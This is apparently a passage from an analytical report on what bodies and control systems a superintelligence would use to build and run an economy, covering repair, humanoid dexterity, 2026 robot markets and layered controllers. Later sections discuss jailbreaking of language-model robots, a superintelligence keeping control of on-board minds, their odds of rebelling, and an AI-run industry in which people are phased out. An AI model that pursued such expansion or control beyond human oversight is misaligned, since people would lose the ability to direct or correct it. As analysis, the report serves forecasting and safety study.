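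The same rule explains this result and the one for mills and arms, though they seem to conflict. Molecular mills grow faster because they are light relative to their output, while much modern industrial machinery is expensive relative to its output and pays off mainly by saving wages. An AI that wanted to expand quickly would use specialised machines where they reduced the total amount of equipment, and plentiful general labour where they didn't. Binder is confident about the savings from removing offices and other facilities for people, but much less so about cheap labour replacing machinery, because the evidence for that comes from small changes in wages and he has to extend it to a collapse in the cost of labour that no economy has seen.

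## Installation, repair and the case for a general-purpose body

Installing and repairing the machines in a growing economy takes only about 6% of the labour in Binder's model, but this work varies more than any other kind. It is the best case for general-purpose bodies, because a superintelligence could not build a special machine in advance for a fault it had not foreseen.

### Why repairs suit a general machine

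Repair is less predictable than factory work such as bending the same bracket on a press all day. Whoever does the repair first has to find the fault, which might be a leaking seal, a loose terminal or a worn bearing, and then reach it past everything else the builders installed there.

Suppose a plant has 2,000 kinds of fault, each of which happens twice a year and takes an hour to fix. One general-purpose machine could do those 4,000 hours of work in less than half a year of running time. With single-purpose machines, the plant would need 2,000, each working two hours a year. If the general-purpose machine cost $20,000, the single-purpose ones would have to cost less than $10 each to be cheaper in total, which is implausible even if design were free. The example exaggerates, because many faults are alike, but even if each single-purpose machine could fix 50 kinds of fault, the plant would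 still need 40 of them, and they would have to cost less than $500 each.

Cotra and Lee debate how far this reasoning goes. Cotra applies her analogy with language models to the many rare jobs, including "new and surprising tasks" that no designer planned for and maintaining the robots.

Physical differences between tasks weaken the analogy for hauling ore, but they matter much less for repairs. Human mechanics keep a wide variety of equipment running with one kind of body and a van full of tools, so a robot with similar reach, strength and touch would be general enough for this work.

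Existing equipment was built for human reach, which is also a reason to make a general-purpose robot roughly human in shape. Lee mentions workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and move through crawl spaces to connect them. A good enough humanoid could take over these jobs without changes to the poles or crawl spaces. Binder writes that if humanoids could do such work at a reasonable cost, there would be little left to argue about.

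### What present bodies can do

It is hard to tell how much of this work today's humanoids could do with a better mind. Cotra attributes their limits mainly to poor control, and Binder tries to separate the effects of control and hardware by looking at *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. When the robot maker 1X showed its household humanoid, NEO, to the *Wall Street Journal*, a remote operator wearing a headset made it load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. This showed that the robot's body could do these things, though not that its software could. Steering through a headset is clumsy, so a better controller might be able to do more with the same body.

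These were all light jobs. Binder has seen no humanoid dig or use power tools, and he finds it hard to judge reliability from choreographed videos. He attributes the gaps to the makers' focus on selling home robots, which need to be safe more than strong. Industrial arms already lift far more than a person can, and some are sealed for use in foundries, so he thinks building a tougher humanoid would be ordinary engineering.

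This conclusion may be hasty, because a strong industrial arm is usually heavy and bolted to the floor. Binder himself says that no actuator yet combines the strength, precision and give of a human arm. For jobs that need a hard push, he suggests a robot could clip itself to the structure or clamp onto a heavy cart. People also push about three times harder when braced against something firm.

Binder's general machines for construction would look little like people. For groundwork, he imagines something like a small demolition robot with arms and interchangeable tools. For work at height, he would replace the basket of an ordinary boom lift with arms. He says nobody sells a general construction machine like this because it would sit idle without a capable enough controller.

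### Wear, breakdowns and simpler robots

Lee accepts that robots can already walk and pick things up, but he doubts that their hands are good enough or that they would last. A prototype might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions. Simpler robots have also spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he saw wheeled robots delivering lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but they still aren't. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects that reliability, maintenance labour and thin profit margins all played a part.

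An AI with no human mechanics would have to use its robots' own time for repairs. Suppose a humanoid runs for a week, or 168 hours, before it fails, and another humanoid takes 20 hours to fix it. The fleet would spend about 12% of its running time repairing itself. If each repair took 84 hours, it would spend half, and if each took 168 hours, the robots would do nothing but fix one another. A fleet that ran for ten weeks between failures, with 20-hour repairs, would spend only about 1%. Robots that failed often could therefore be usable if repairs were quick, although factories would have to keep making new elbows and knees. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoids could manage with ones that broke down every week, but he thinks it would need far more than a thousand.

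Lee points out that a simpler robot can do 90% of a task if a person puts a box of parts beside it. That is a strong argument about what firms will buy while they can hire that person. Without people, a machine would have to move the box, but one carrier could serve many simple robots. If each robot needed a new box every half hour and a delivery took a minute, a single carrier could supply 30 of them. It wouldn't need legs, and might not need good hands. Binder points out that Amazon already runs more than a million wheeled robots in its warehouses. Without people, Lee's factory would therefore use a mix of machines, with general-purpose bodies kept mainly for repairs.

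Lee also concedes that if humanoids became very cheap and reliable but kept their poor hands, they could still do most tasks, perhaps after somebody had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Cotra wants to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving, and to know whether a really good hand is beyond anybody's ability or could be built for $100 million but isn't profitable yet.

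### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoids will not become good with their hands despite the large sums investors are spending on training them. Brooks has long experience with the problem, having founded a company that sold thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies to factories. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, because he now builds wheeled warehouse robots.

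Brooks writes that engineers have tried to make robots handle objects for more than 65 years, yet the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. One German company sells more than 1,000 versions of it. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Factories have instead bought a different simple gripper for each kind of part, as the break-even model would predict when grippers are cheap.

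He then describes what human hands can feel. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several attempts, dropped matches and took four times as long.

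Humanoid makers hope that robots will learn dexterity from examples, as computers learned to recognise speech and write text. Brooks replies that those successes depended on signals engineers already knew how to capture. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound listeners need to understand speech. Cameras did much the same for sight, as did writing for language. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. When Brooks wrote, Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure planned to train their robots mainly on videos of people working, which show how fingers move but not what they feel.

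One reader objected that language models also learned without the senses people use. Brooks himself says most researchers, including him, were astonished that these models worked so well with no direct experience of the world. Video might be enough for learning dexterity, as text was for learning language. But the same reader added that nobody has anything like an internet's worth of data on dexterity.

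Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. When a reader asks whether slow robots could still be useful, he replies that he is arguing only that current methods won't learn the tasks. A superintelligence would not be limited to those methods. It could design better sensors and record touch data itself, as researchers at MIT have begun to do with a robot hand fixed beside a person's hand. The forecast is therefore better evidence about when firms will have dexterous robots than about whether a superintelligence could build one.

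Brooks also warns against standing within three metres of a full-sized walking humanoid. These robots stay upright by pumping energy into their legs, and he estimates that a robot twice as tall needs eight times as much energy, so a fall can injure anyone nearby. In a plant with no people, a fall would endanger the equipment instead.

He expects the problem to change the robots' shape. He predicts that within 15 years, machines called humanoids will have wheels, one to three arms, and grippers or suction cups instead of fingers, and that there will be many kinds for different jobs. Binder's "somewhat-humanoid" bodies would fit this description quite well.

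### How much work needs a good hand?

Binder agrees that robot hands are much less capable than human ones but thinks this matters little for industry. People whose fingertips have gone permanently numb learn to guide their hands by sight. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and work on building sites with a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and gives almost no sense of touch. He also points out that people could do many tasks in mittens, though slowly and clumsily. Machines often don't need a hand where a person would, because a tool such as a welding torch can be mounted directly on the arm.

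A reader had already made a similar argument to Brooks, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she could not reach into a bag and pick out the right object by feel, as many factory workers do all day. He added that people without arms can also live full lives, but they can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the jobs.

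Brooks and Binder are mostly answering different questions. Brooks disputes the claim that humanoids will do every human job without any restructuring. Binder's argument requires them to do only most jobs, and allows the rest to be restructured. The evidence about numb hands seems to support both. The woman in the Swedish experiment did light the match, but she took 28 seconds instead of seven. A robot that was equally slow but worked all 168 hours of the week would do about as much work as a person working 42 hours. Slowness would matter more in an urgent repair, when a production line might be waiting.

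Brooks also refers to a list of 15 tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed in 2025 as an Olympics for humanoids. They include hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Binder reports that within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of the tasks with ordinary vision and simple grippers. Holson has since posted a harder set, which remains undone. Brooks's essay discounts videos of single tasks because the skill doesn't carry over to other tasks, so the demonstrations don't refute him, but they suggest that robots can do more without touch sensing than his essay implies.

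### Humanoids in late 2026

Research firms agree that sales of humanoids are growing fast, but their counts differ. For 2025, Omdia estimated shipments of roughly 13,000 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), while Counterpoint Research put installations at 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 (GDN Online, 2026), and Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). Makers shipped over 16,000 more between July and September, bringing Counterpoint's total for the first nine months to more than 38,000 (IT之家, 2026, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*).

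The market for industrial robots is much larger. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025 and had 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) reports that the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026.

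| | Humanoids | Industrial robots |
|---|---|---|
| New in 2025 | 13,000 to 16,000 | more than 600,000 |
| New in 2026 | more than 38,000 by the end of September | 655,000 (forecast for the year) |
| Later forecasts | 500,000 to 1.2 million by 2030 | 806,000 in 2029 |

Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000 humanoids, or roughly one for every 93 industrial robots in operation. The low forecast for 2030 is from Smart Analytics Global, and IDC (2026) has a similar forecast of more than 510,000. The high forecast is from Bank of America, which also expects 90,000 humanoids in 2026. Makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last three months of the year to reach 90,000, based on Counterpoint's count.

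Few humanoid robots do industrial work. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, performances, research or producing training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), however, puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. Much of the difference may come from the word "commercial", which could cover a robot that greets visitors in a shop.

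Service work drove most of the growth in humanoid robots in the third quarter. IT之家 reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 of them at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses were still testing whether the robots were useful, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

Humanoid robot prices are already low. Binder gives $13,500 for Unitree's G1 and $20,000 for 1X's NEO, less than the $34,000 arm that the Californian valve maker bought. A $20,000 humanoid that ran 20 hours a day and lasted one year would cost about $2.70 an hour before power and repairs. But if it worked at a tenth of a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $27. The robot's price therefore matters less than how long it lasts and how much it gets done.

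Makers have published much less about output than about sales. AgiBot's G-series robots load machines and assemble parts for two Chinese manufacturers, and IT之家 describes their contribution to productivity as steadily rising, but gives no comparison with human workers. Buyers' decisions give some indication of how useful the robots are. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* reports the International Federation of Robotics' first count of humanoids, which found about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Buyers wanted many of these to generate training data. Carmakers testing humanoids usually had fewer than ten, which would be surprising if the robots were already cheaper than workers. That fits Lee's doubts about the hardware, but Cotra would expect the same if the bodies were adequate and the software was not.

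### Designing equipment for machines to repair

So far the argument has taken the equipment as given, but a superintelligence that designed its own factories could change what breaks, where it breaks and what it takes to fix it.

Factory engineers have already used machines to replace much of the worker's manual skill. Automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from the force needed to turn the screw. Ultrasonic welders join wires, and a robot can lay a bead of sealant where a person would have pressed a gasket into place. Somebody often still has to feed and position the parts, but that takes much less dexterity. These methods work when the parts can be brought to the machine, but a repair usually requires taking the machine to whatever needs fixing.

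*Repair by replacement* gets round this. A simple machine swaps the whole failed module for a spare, and specialised equipment repairs the old one on a bench. Airlines and data centres already work this way. Suppose a plant has 1,000 identical pumps, each of which fails about once every two years. About 1.4 fail per day on average, and if a bench repair takes five days, about seven pumps are away at a time. Fifteen spares would nearly always be enough, so the plant would need only 1.5% more pumps. If it had 100 different designs of pump, it would need at least 100 spares to have one of each, or 10% more. An AI that standardised its equipment could therefore repair by replacement much more cheaply than today's firms do.

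Prefabrication does the same for installation. Manufacturers already build and test whole power rooms in factories, then ship them to the site as single units. This turns awkward wiring and pipework on a building site into ordinary factory work.

The modules also have to fit together without skilled hands. Binder suggests dowel pins, which guide a part into position, and connectors that machines can join, like those engineers already use for construction on the seabed. If designers routed every cable where a machine could reach it, nobody would have to thread wires through a conduit afterwards.

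These changes weaken the case for humanoids in particular. Swapping a 300-kilogram pump takes strength and accurate positioning, and a wheeled lift could do it better than a machine with legs and fingers. But every added connector is another part that can fail, and some equipment works better when its parts are packed tightly together, so an AI might still build some machines that are hard to repair.

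### Work by feel, loose cables and unexpected damage

Binder thinks some tasks would defeat today's machines, and he expects repairs done by feel to be the last of these that machines learn to do. Such repairs include plugging in a connector behind a flange or undoing a fastener deep inside a cabinet. Brooks's objection is strongest here because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. Better sensors would help, and so might a thin arm with a camera at its tip, which could see into places where a person has to feel around.

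Cables are also difficult, because they have no fixed shape and nearly every wiring harness is different, so cheap labour has been more economical than fixed automation. Laboratory robots are only beginning to press single wires into clamps. Part of the difficulty is predicting how a loose cable will move, which Binder thinks recent video models are becoming good at. An AI could also use fewer loose cables, for instance by building the wiring into rigid panels.

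Designers can't plan for every kind of damage, though. Dowel pins guide a module into place only if the frame is straight. After a fire or flood, the frame may be bent, the connectors full of mud and the swapping machine itself broken. A repairer would then have to cut, clean and improvise, so Cotra's argument about surprising tasks fully applies. A few general bodies with good hands would be useful insurance, even at a plant that rarely needed them.

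Equipment built for human hands would also remain for some time, but its share would shrink quickly if the economy grew as fast as Binder's estimates suggest. After five doublings, the old equipment would make up about 3% of the total, even if the AI never scrapped any. The AI could replace an old pump instead of repairing it. Replacing an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which people now maintain, would be much harder because only one company makes them.

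## How one mind would control many machines

A superintelligence would have to steer large numbers of machines at once, whether it built humanoids, haul trucks or a mixture, and many would be far from its data centres. Engineers already divide this work between a large model, which chooses what to do, and a small computer on or near the machine, the *local controller*, which runs the fast movements. How they divide it affects the choice of bodies because it determines how much intelligence each machine needs on board.

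### Slow planners and fast local controllers

Figure's *Helix* describes how the American robot maker splits control between two neural networks that run at the same time, because large models react too slowly to steer a moving hand. The larger network has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction, and updates the robot's goal seven to nine times a second. The smaller one has 80 million parameters and turns the latest goal into positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

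Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third network underneath, with only 10 million parameters, which controls balance and contact 1,000 times a second. It learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and from practice in simulation, and Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The top layer can now issue a command such as walking to the dishwasher without planning any footsteps. Figure's main evidence is a four-minute video in which a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 actions. The video shows that the layers can work together, but Figure gives no success rate.

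A machine's controller has to react fastest when the machine touches something. Suppose a steel finger closes on a steel part at 10 centimetres a second, and the part pushes back with 100 newtons (roughly the weight of 10 kilograms) for every millimetre the finger travels too far. If the controller reacts within 1 millisecond (ms), the finger overshoots by a tenth of a millimetre and presses with 10 newtons. After 10 ms it presses with 100 newtons. After 250 ms the force would be 2,500 newtons, which would probably break something.

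A delay of 250 ms is realistic for a large model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's first system of this kind, whose main model ran in a distant data centre. Engineers cut that model's response time from seconds to under 160 ms, and the whole path from camera image to movement command took about 250 ms. The robot still moved smoothly because each response contained a batch of movements, which it carried out at 50 a second. It would complete 12 or 13 of them while waiting 250 ms for an update. Although it made 50 movements a second, the robot would therefore need at least about 250 ms to react to dropping a cup.

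### How far away the planner can be

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A controller has to receive a sensor reading before it can send a command back, so the signal covers the distance twice:

delay in ms = 2 × distance in km / 200

A 1,000 km link therefore adds 10 ms to a control loop, even if the computing takes no time. If a loop must close within 1 ms, its controller can be at most 100 km away. The table applies the same formula to other loops.

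| Job | Time for one cycle | Greatest distance to the controller, with instant computing |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and contact in Helix 02 | 1 ms | 100 km |
| Whole-body movement in Helix 02 | 5 ms | 500 km |
| Choosing goals in the first Helix | about 125 ms | about 12,500 km |
| Adjusting a cooling plant every five minutes | 300,000 ms | anywhere on Earth |

The real limits are tighter, because cables don't run in straight lines and the network equipment and computers take up part of each cycle. If the equipment and computers used 80% of the cycle, the controller for the 1 ms loop would have to be within 20 km of the machine.

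A superintelligence could speed up computing but not light. Computing time currently matters more than distance. Moving the data centre in *Gemini Robotics* 1,000 km farther away would add 10 ms to a delay of 250 ms, or 4%. If better chips cut the main model's computing time from 160 ms to 1.6 ms, the extra 10 ms for distance would be about six times as long.

The computer controlling a machine doesn't have to be inside it. A factory could run all its robot arms and humanoids from one server room over a short link, and the humanoids would need little more computing hardware on board than the arms. Machines that travel, or that work where the link is poor, have a stronger reason to carry their own computers.

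Engineers can also train a local controller to work with delayed plans. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) proposes a design in which a large model on a remote server plans from a camera image that is already out of date. A smaller vision network on the robot processes the current scene, and a third component combines the old plan with the new view. The local part uses the latest plan it has without waiting for a new one. Training includes random delays so that the robot learns to act on outdated plans. Figure did something similar by offsetting the inputs of its two networks during training to match the delay on the real robot.

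### Mines, factories and cooling plants

Controlling many different machines from one centre is an old idea in heavy industry. The mining company Rio Tinto oversees its iron ore mines in Western Australia, with their driverless trucks and trains, from a centre in Perth about 1,500 km away. By the formula above, that distance adds a delay of at least 15 ms. A truck travelling at 60 km an hour moves 25 centimetres in that time, which hardly matters. But if the connection failed for ten seconds, the truck would travel about 170 metres. So the truck carries its own computer for steering and braking mainly because connections fail, whereas a robot's fingers need a nearby computer even with a perfect connection, because of the delay.

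These operations still employ people. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, reports that automation has cut the usual crew at an oil well from 20 to five. When driverless trucks replaced 100 drivers at one mine, Rio Tinto found other work for all of them. Walsh also describes a plant near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots since 2001, around the clock and without lights or heating. This is about as close as industry has come to machines that build machines, but the robots do familiar work in a building that FANUC designed for them.

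Cooling is closer to what an AI would need for its own survival. In 2016 DeepMind said that recommendations from its machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%. Two years later Google let such a system run the equipment directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would change energy use, and picked the settings expected to use the least energy within safety limits. It discarded any action whose effect it could not predict with confidence. The plant's local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch the plant back to conventional rules at any time. The savings began at about 12% and rose to about 30% as the system gathered data.

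Those are the company's own figures for its own buildings, and the size of the saving depends on how well the old controls worked. In live trials that DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane described in 2022, a learned controller saved about 9% at one commercial site and 13% at another. Both results came from adjusting existing equipment, without a general-purpose body. The controller's main advantage was that it could adjust different machines together, which matters because a change that helps one may make another work harder.

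### One model for many bodies

A thousand different machines would be awkward to run if each needed its own laboriously trained model. So far, one model can control several different robot bodies, though most of the evidence comes from robot arms.

The model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) controlled three robots without extra training for any of them: a pair of light ALOHA arms, a pair of Franka industrial research arms, and a humanoid called Apollo. Each robot could also do some tasks that only one of the others had training data for. The developers used a training method meant to find what the robots' movements have in common. It helped least on the humanoid, and they suggest its body may be too unlike the other two. But the humanoid gained the most from the other robots' data, because it had so little of its own.

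A planner above this model divides a job into steps. To pack a suitcase for London, it might check the weather forecast and then send the action model a plain-language instruction to put the raincoat in. The planner uses the action model as a tool, much as it uses a web search. The tool need not be a robot with hands, so a planner could call a crane or a chiller in the same way.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as controlling robots "from feet to fingertips". According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a single trained version ran the Apollo 2 with two different kinds of hand, as well as a two-armed Franka with a simple gripper. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists DeepMind's published success rates.

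| Body | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Picking objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking objects off the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with Sharpa hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Closing a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Two-armed Franka with gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Collecting a set of tools | 78.9% |
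| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The tasks differ, so we can't use the figures to rank the bodies, but the simplest body had no very bad results and the more elaborate ones had several. Even the best of these rates would be poor for a factory with nobody to pick up what the robots dropped. A successor came out in November, and Parada (2026) claims improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

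Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of variety in *OmniAct*. They generated about a million different robot arms by computer and trained one model on successful demonstrations from some 800,000 of them. Most random designs were unusable, since 84.4% collided with themselves and 97.5% of the rest could not reach and grasp a set of sample objects, leaving about one design in 250. The model receives each joint's position and direction of movement in the same coordinates as the camera image. This lets it relate the arm's elbow to a cup on the table, and lets the same network control arms with different numbers of joints.

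In simulation, the model succeeded 63.0% of the time with arms and rooms that were not in its training data. A rival trained on the same demonstrations, but without the description of the joints, succeeded 57.9% of the time. A well-known model that its makers had trained on real Franka arms succeeded 17.8% of the time. Fan and colleagues then tested their model on two physical arms that were also new to it, and it completed 14 of 20 pick-and-place attempts on the first and 13 of 20 on the second. The best competitor, in versions made specially for each arm, completed 14 and 7. The second arm was shorter and lighter than nearly all the arms in the training set, and the rival without the joint description failed every attempt with it. With only 20 attempts on each arm, some of the gap between 13 and 7 may be luck.

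The model also moved differently with different bodies. When an object was at the edge of a short arm's reach, the arm approached it from the side, almost level with the table, while a longer arm picked up the same object from above.

Training on half as many different arms lowered success in simulation by 6.5 percentage points, and training on an eighth as many lowered it by 26.8. An AI that already ran many kinds of machine might therefore learn each new kind more easily, which would reduce one drawback of specialisation.

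Fan and colleagues also gave some of the tasks to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model. It succeeded in 41.1% of a much smaller sample, against 64.7% for their own model on the same kinds of task. With twice as many steps it reached 54.8%, mostly by retrying in a different way. A general model can apparently do some tasks with an arm it has never used, but more slowly than a small model built for the purpose, which is roughly what the layered design assumes.

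These robots were all single arms, and their tasks were to pick things up, put them down, and open and close things. Fan and colleagues leave two-armed robots, humanoids, tools and vehicles for later work. But an AI would not need one model to control both an excavator and a taping head if it could train a separate local controller for each with little enough data. In *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, Google DeepMind claims that a small model can adapt to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples. At that rate, a thousand kinds of machine would need at most 200,000 examples. If each example took a minute, a hundred machines working in parallel could produce them in about 33 hours.

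That estimate is optimistic, because a model can adapt to a new robot without mastering its job, and Google DeepMind (2026) has evaluated the small model mainly on standing, two-armed tasks. But unless the real number is thousands of times higher, teaching many different machines would cost much less than building them.

### Faulty and captured machines

Single-purpose machines are safer for their owner if a fault or an intruder takes control of one. A taping head could only do its taping badly, while a humanoid that can use tools could cut cables, open valves or let in other machines. Phoenix and Drexler used much the same reasoning to argue that a part that escaped from a nanoscale factory would be harmless.

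A narrow machine can also accept fewer instructions. A chiller might take only a water temperature and reject any number outside a fixed range, so clever wording couldn't make it do something else. Robots that follow ordinary language are easier to manipulate. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, review research which found that robots built on language models inherit their weakness to *jailbreaking*, where a cleverly worded request gets past the model's safety rules. They warn that an attacker could also arrange a visual scene that leads a robot to a dangerous action. A superintelligence would presumably be much harder to fool, but the smaller models on its machines might not be.

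A single-purpose machine can still be dangerous. A loaded haul truck, for example, could flatten a substation. And if one planner controls every machine, anyone who took over the planner would control the whole fleet, whatever shape the machines were.

Limits inside the local controller protect against both problems. The controller can keep a truck inside a marked area, or an arm below a set speed, without reasoning about why. The planner can add a different sort of check. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planning model that halts a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. But planners are imprecise about timing. Innovation Post reports that when the same model had to identify the moment at which an action should stop or was complete, it was right 91.3% of the time and off by 0.96 seconds on average. An arm moving at half a metre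 a second travels almost half a metre in that time. A planner can judge whether a job is a bad idea, but it can't replace a force limit that acts within a millisecond. Google DeepMind recommends a layered approach to safety, with a planning model like this one as the upper layer.

### Machines with capable minds on board

A machine that can't think has the disadvantage of needing a connection. If a flood, a cut cable or an attack isolated a mine, trucks that depended on a distant planner would finish their current instructions and stop. Robots with capable minds on board could keep working, repair the connection and deal with whatever had broken it.

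Some robots already run their planners on board. Figure runs both networks of the first Helix on two low-power processors inside the robot, and DeepMind built On-Device 2 for robots that have to work without a network connection. But these are small models. A 2-kilowatt-hour robot battery would run a 12-kilowatt AI server for ten minutes. Unless chips became far more efficient, a humanoid could not run a superintelligence on board and would have to use a smaller, less capable model.

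A system left to run a mine alone for a month would still have to plan, improvise, and judge what its instructions meant in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The superintelligence would then have a version of the problem people have with AI, which is how to be sure that a capable system will keep pursuing the goals it was meant to have.

Training might give the smaller model slightly different goals from the intended ones, and the difference might not show until the model was out of contact. Machines that learned on the job would also change, and those cut off for longest would change the most and be the hardest to check.

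Even perfect copies of a superintelligence could come into conflict. If the original wanted itself to survive, each copy would want its own survival, and two copies could end up competing for the same power station. If the original wanted there to be as many telescopes as possible, every copy would share that goal, and it would make no difference which of them survived.

A superintelligence would have advantages over people in controlling other AIs. It could test a smaller mind in millions of simulated emergencies and would probably understand it much better than we understand our own models. It could overwrite each on-board mind with a fresh copy whenever the connection returned. It could also set a time limit, so that a robot out of contact for a week would shut itself down. But a robot with that limit couldn't keep a mine running through a month without contact, so the superintelligence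 would have to weigh the risk of losing control of the robot against the risk of the mine stopping.

The number of capable minds also affects the risk of rebellion. Suppose an AI had a million robots, each with its own mind, and each mind had a one in ten million chance per year of turning against it. The chance of at least one rebellion a year would be about 10%. If the AI instead put one capable mind in a server room at each of a thousand sites, the chance would be about 0.01%, although a rebellious mind would command a thousand robots instead of one. These figures assume that the minds fail independently. Copies of the same model would probably fail in the same circumstances, in which case having more copies would raise the odds of a rebellion much less, but would make one far more damaging.

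How much a rebellious machine could do would depend partly on its body. A humanoid that could work in a machine shop might be able to build allies, whereas a truck with an equally good mind could only drive. The danger comes from putting a capable mind inside a general-purpose body, and an AI could use both while keeping them separate. It could run humanoids with only simple on-board software from a server room a few hundred metres away, and reserve on-board minds for places where the link was unreliable. The need to keep control therefore seems a weak reason to avoid general-purpose bodies, and a much stronger reason to be careful about which machines can think for themselves.

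### Many interfaces or one shared flaw

Machines of different kinds are more likely to have trouble working together than identical ones. If a site has 100 kinds of machine, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and in the worst case each pair would need its own way of exchanging parts and messages. With a common standard, there would be only 100 connections to design, one for each kind. An AI could impose a standard from the beginning if it designed all its own machines, but not if it inherited the world's existing equipment.

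Each kind of machine can also become a single point of failure. If every design had a 1% chance each year of a hidden flaw that stops all its copies, such as a lubricant that hardens with age, an economy with 100 indispensable designs would have about a 63% chance of losing at least one in a given year. An economy that used one general-purpose body for everything would have only a 1% chance of such a failure, but the failure would stop all work at once, including repairs to the robots.

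The frequent, partial failures would be a nuisance to an AI that could use its other machines for repairs. The rare, total failure might be fatal, particularly if the AI had no human mechanics to help. Guarding against it with two general-purpose bodies that shared no parts or designs would take few extra resources. Both would fail in the same year only about once in ten thousand years, and otherwise one could repair the other. The same reasoning favours mixed systems, as long as some machine outside each group can repair it.

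If one trained model drove a humanoid, a pair of arms and a loader, its mistakes would affect all three, and a trick that fooled one machine might well fool the others despite their different hardware. Using unrelated models would reduce that risk, but each would learn from fewer bodies, and in tests by Fan and colleagues, a model trained on fewer bodies did worse. Fixed limits on speed, force and temperature avoid this drawback because they don't use a learned model, and they would keep working if a machine's planner failed.

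## The first stage: human workers and existing machines

A superintelligence may not be able to start with the machines that would suit it best in the long run. At first it would own at most some servers. The rest of what it could use would be things people had already built, including mines, furnaces, power stations, about five million industrial robots and some tens of thousands of humanoids. There would also be billions of people who can climb a ladder, find a loose terminal behind a panel by touch and learn a new job in a few weeks.

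Most existing machinery is single-purpose, and people do the work it can't. In effect, the world economy is already a mixed system with people as its general-purpose bodies. The easiest way for an AI to start would be to keep this arrangement and give the instructions itself. It is harder to say what would replace the people, and in what order.

### Three stages

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of an AI-run industry into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers. Next, they direct robots and other actuators in factories that need no people. Finally, very small machines build a very wide range of things, limited only by physics. Davidson and Hadshar add that people might choose to stop at some point, so none of this is inevitable.

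They put human labour first because directing it takes only better thinking, and they expect AI to master thinking before physical work. Autonomous factories would also need good robots in large numbers, and making the first few million would take years even with a perfected design. The stages would overlap, with people keeping the jobs at which they still had a strong advantage until robots improved enough to take those too.

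Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill, keeps the first stage but calls the others "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". The newer names are better for discussing bodies, because a replicator could be a whole industrial district with nothing in it that looks like a robot.

### What AI direction could add to human labour

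Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing phones or other sensors so that an AI could follow what each was doing and advise them as they worked. It could use the same recordings to improve how a whole factory ran, and could adjust the plan for a large project whenever one crew fell behind. Forethought estimates that all this might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
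|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
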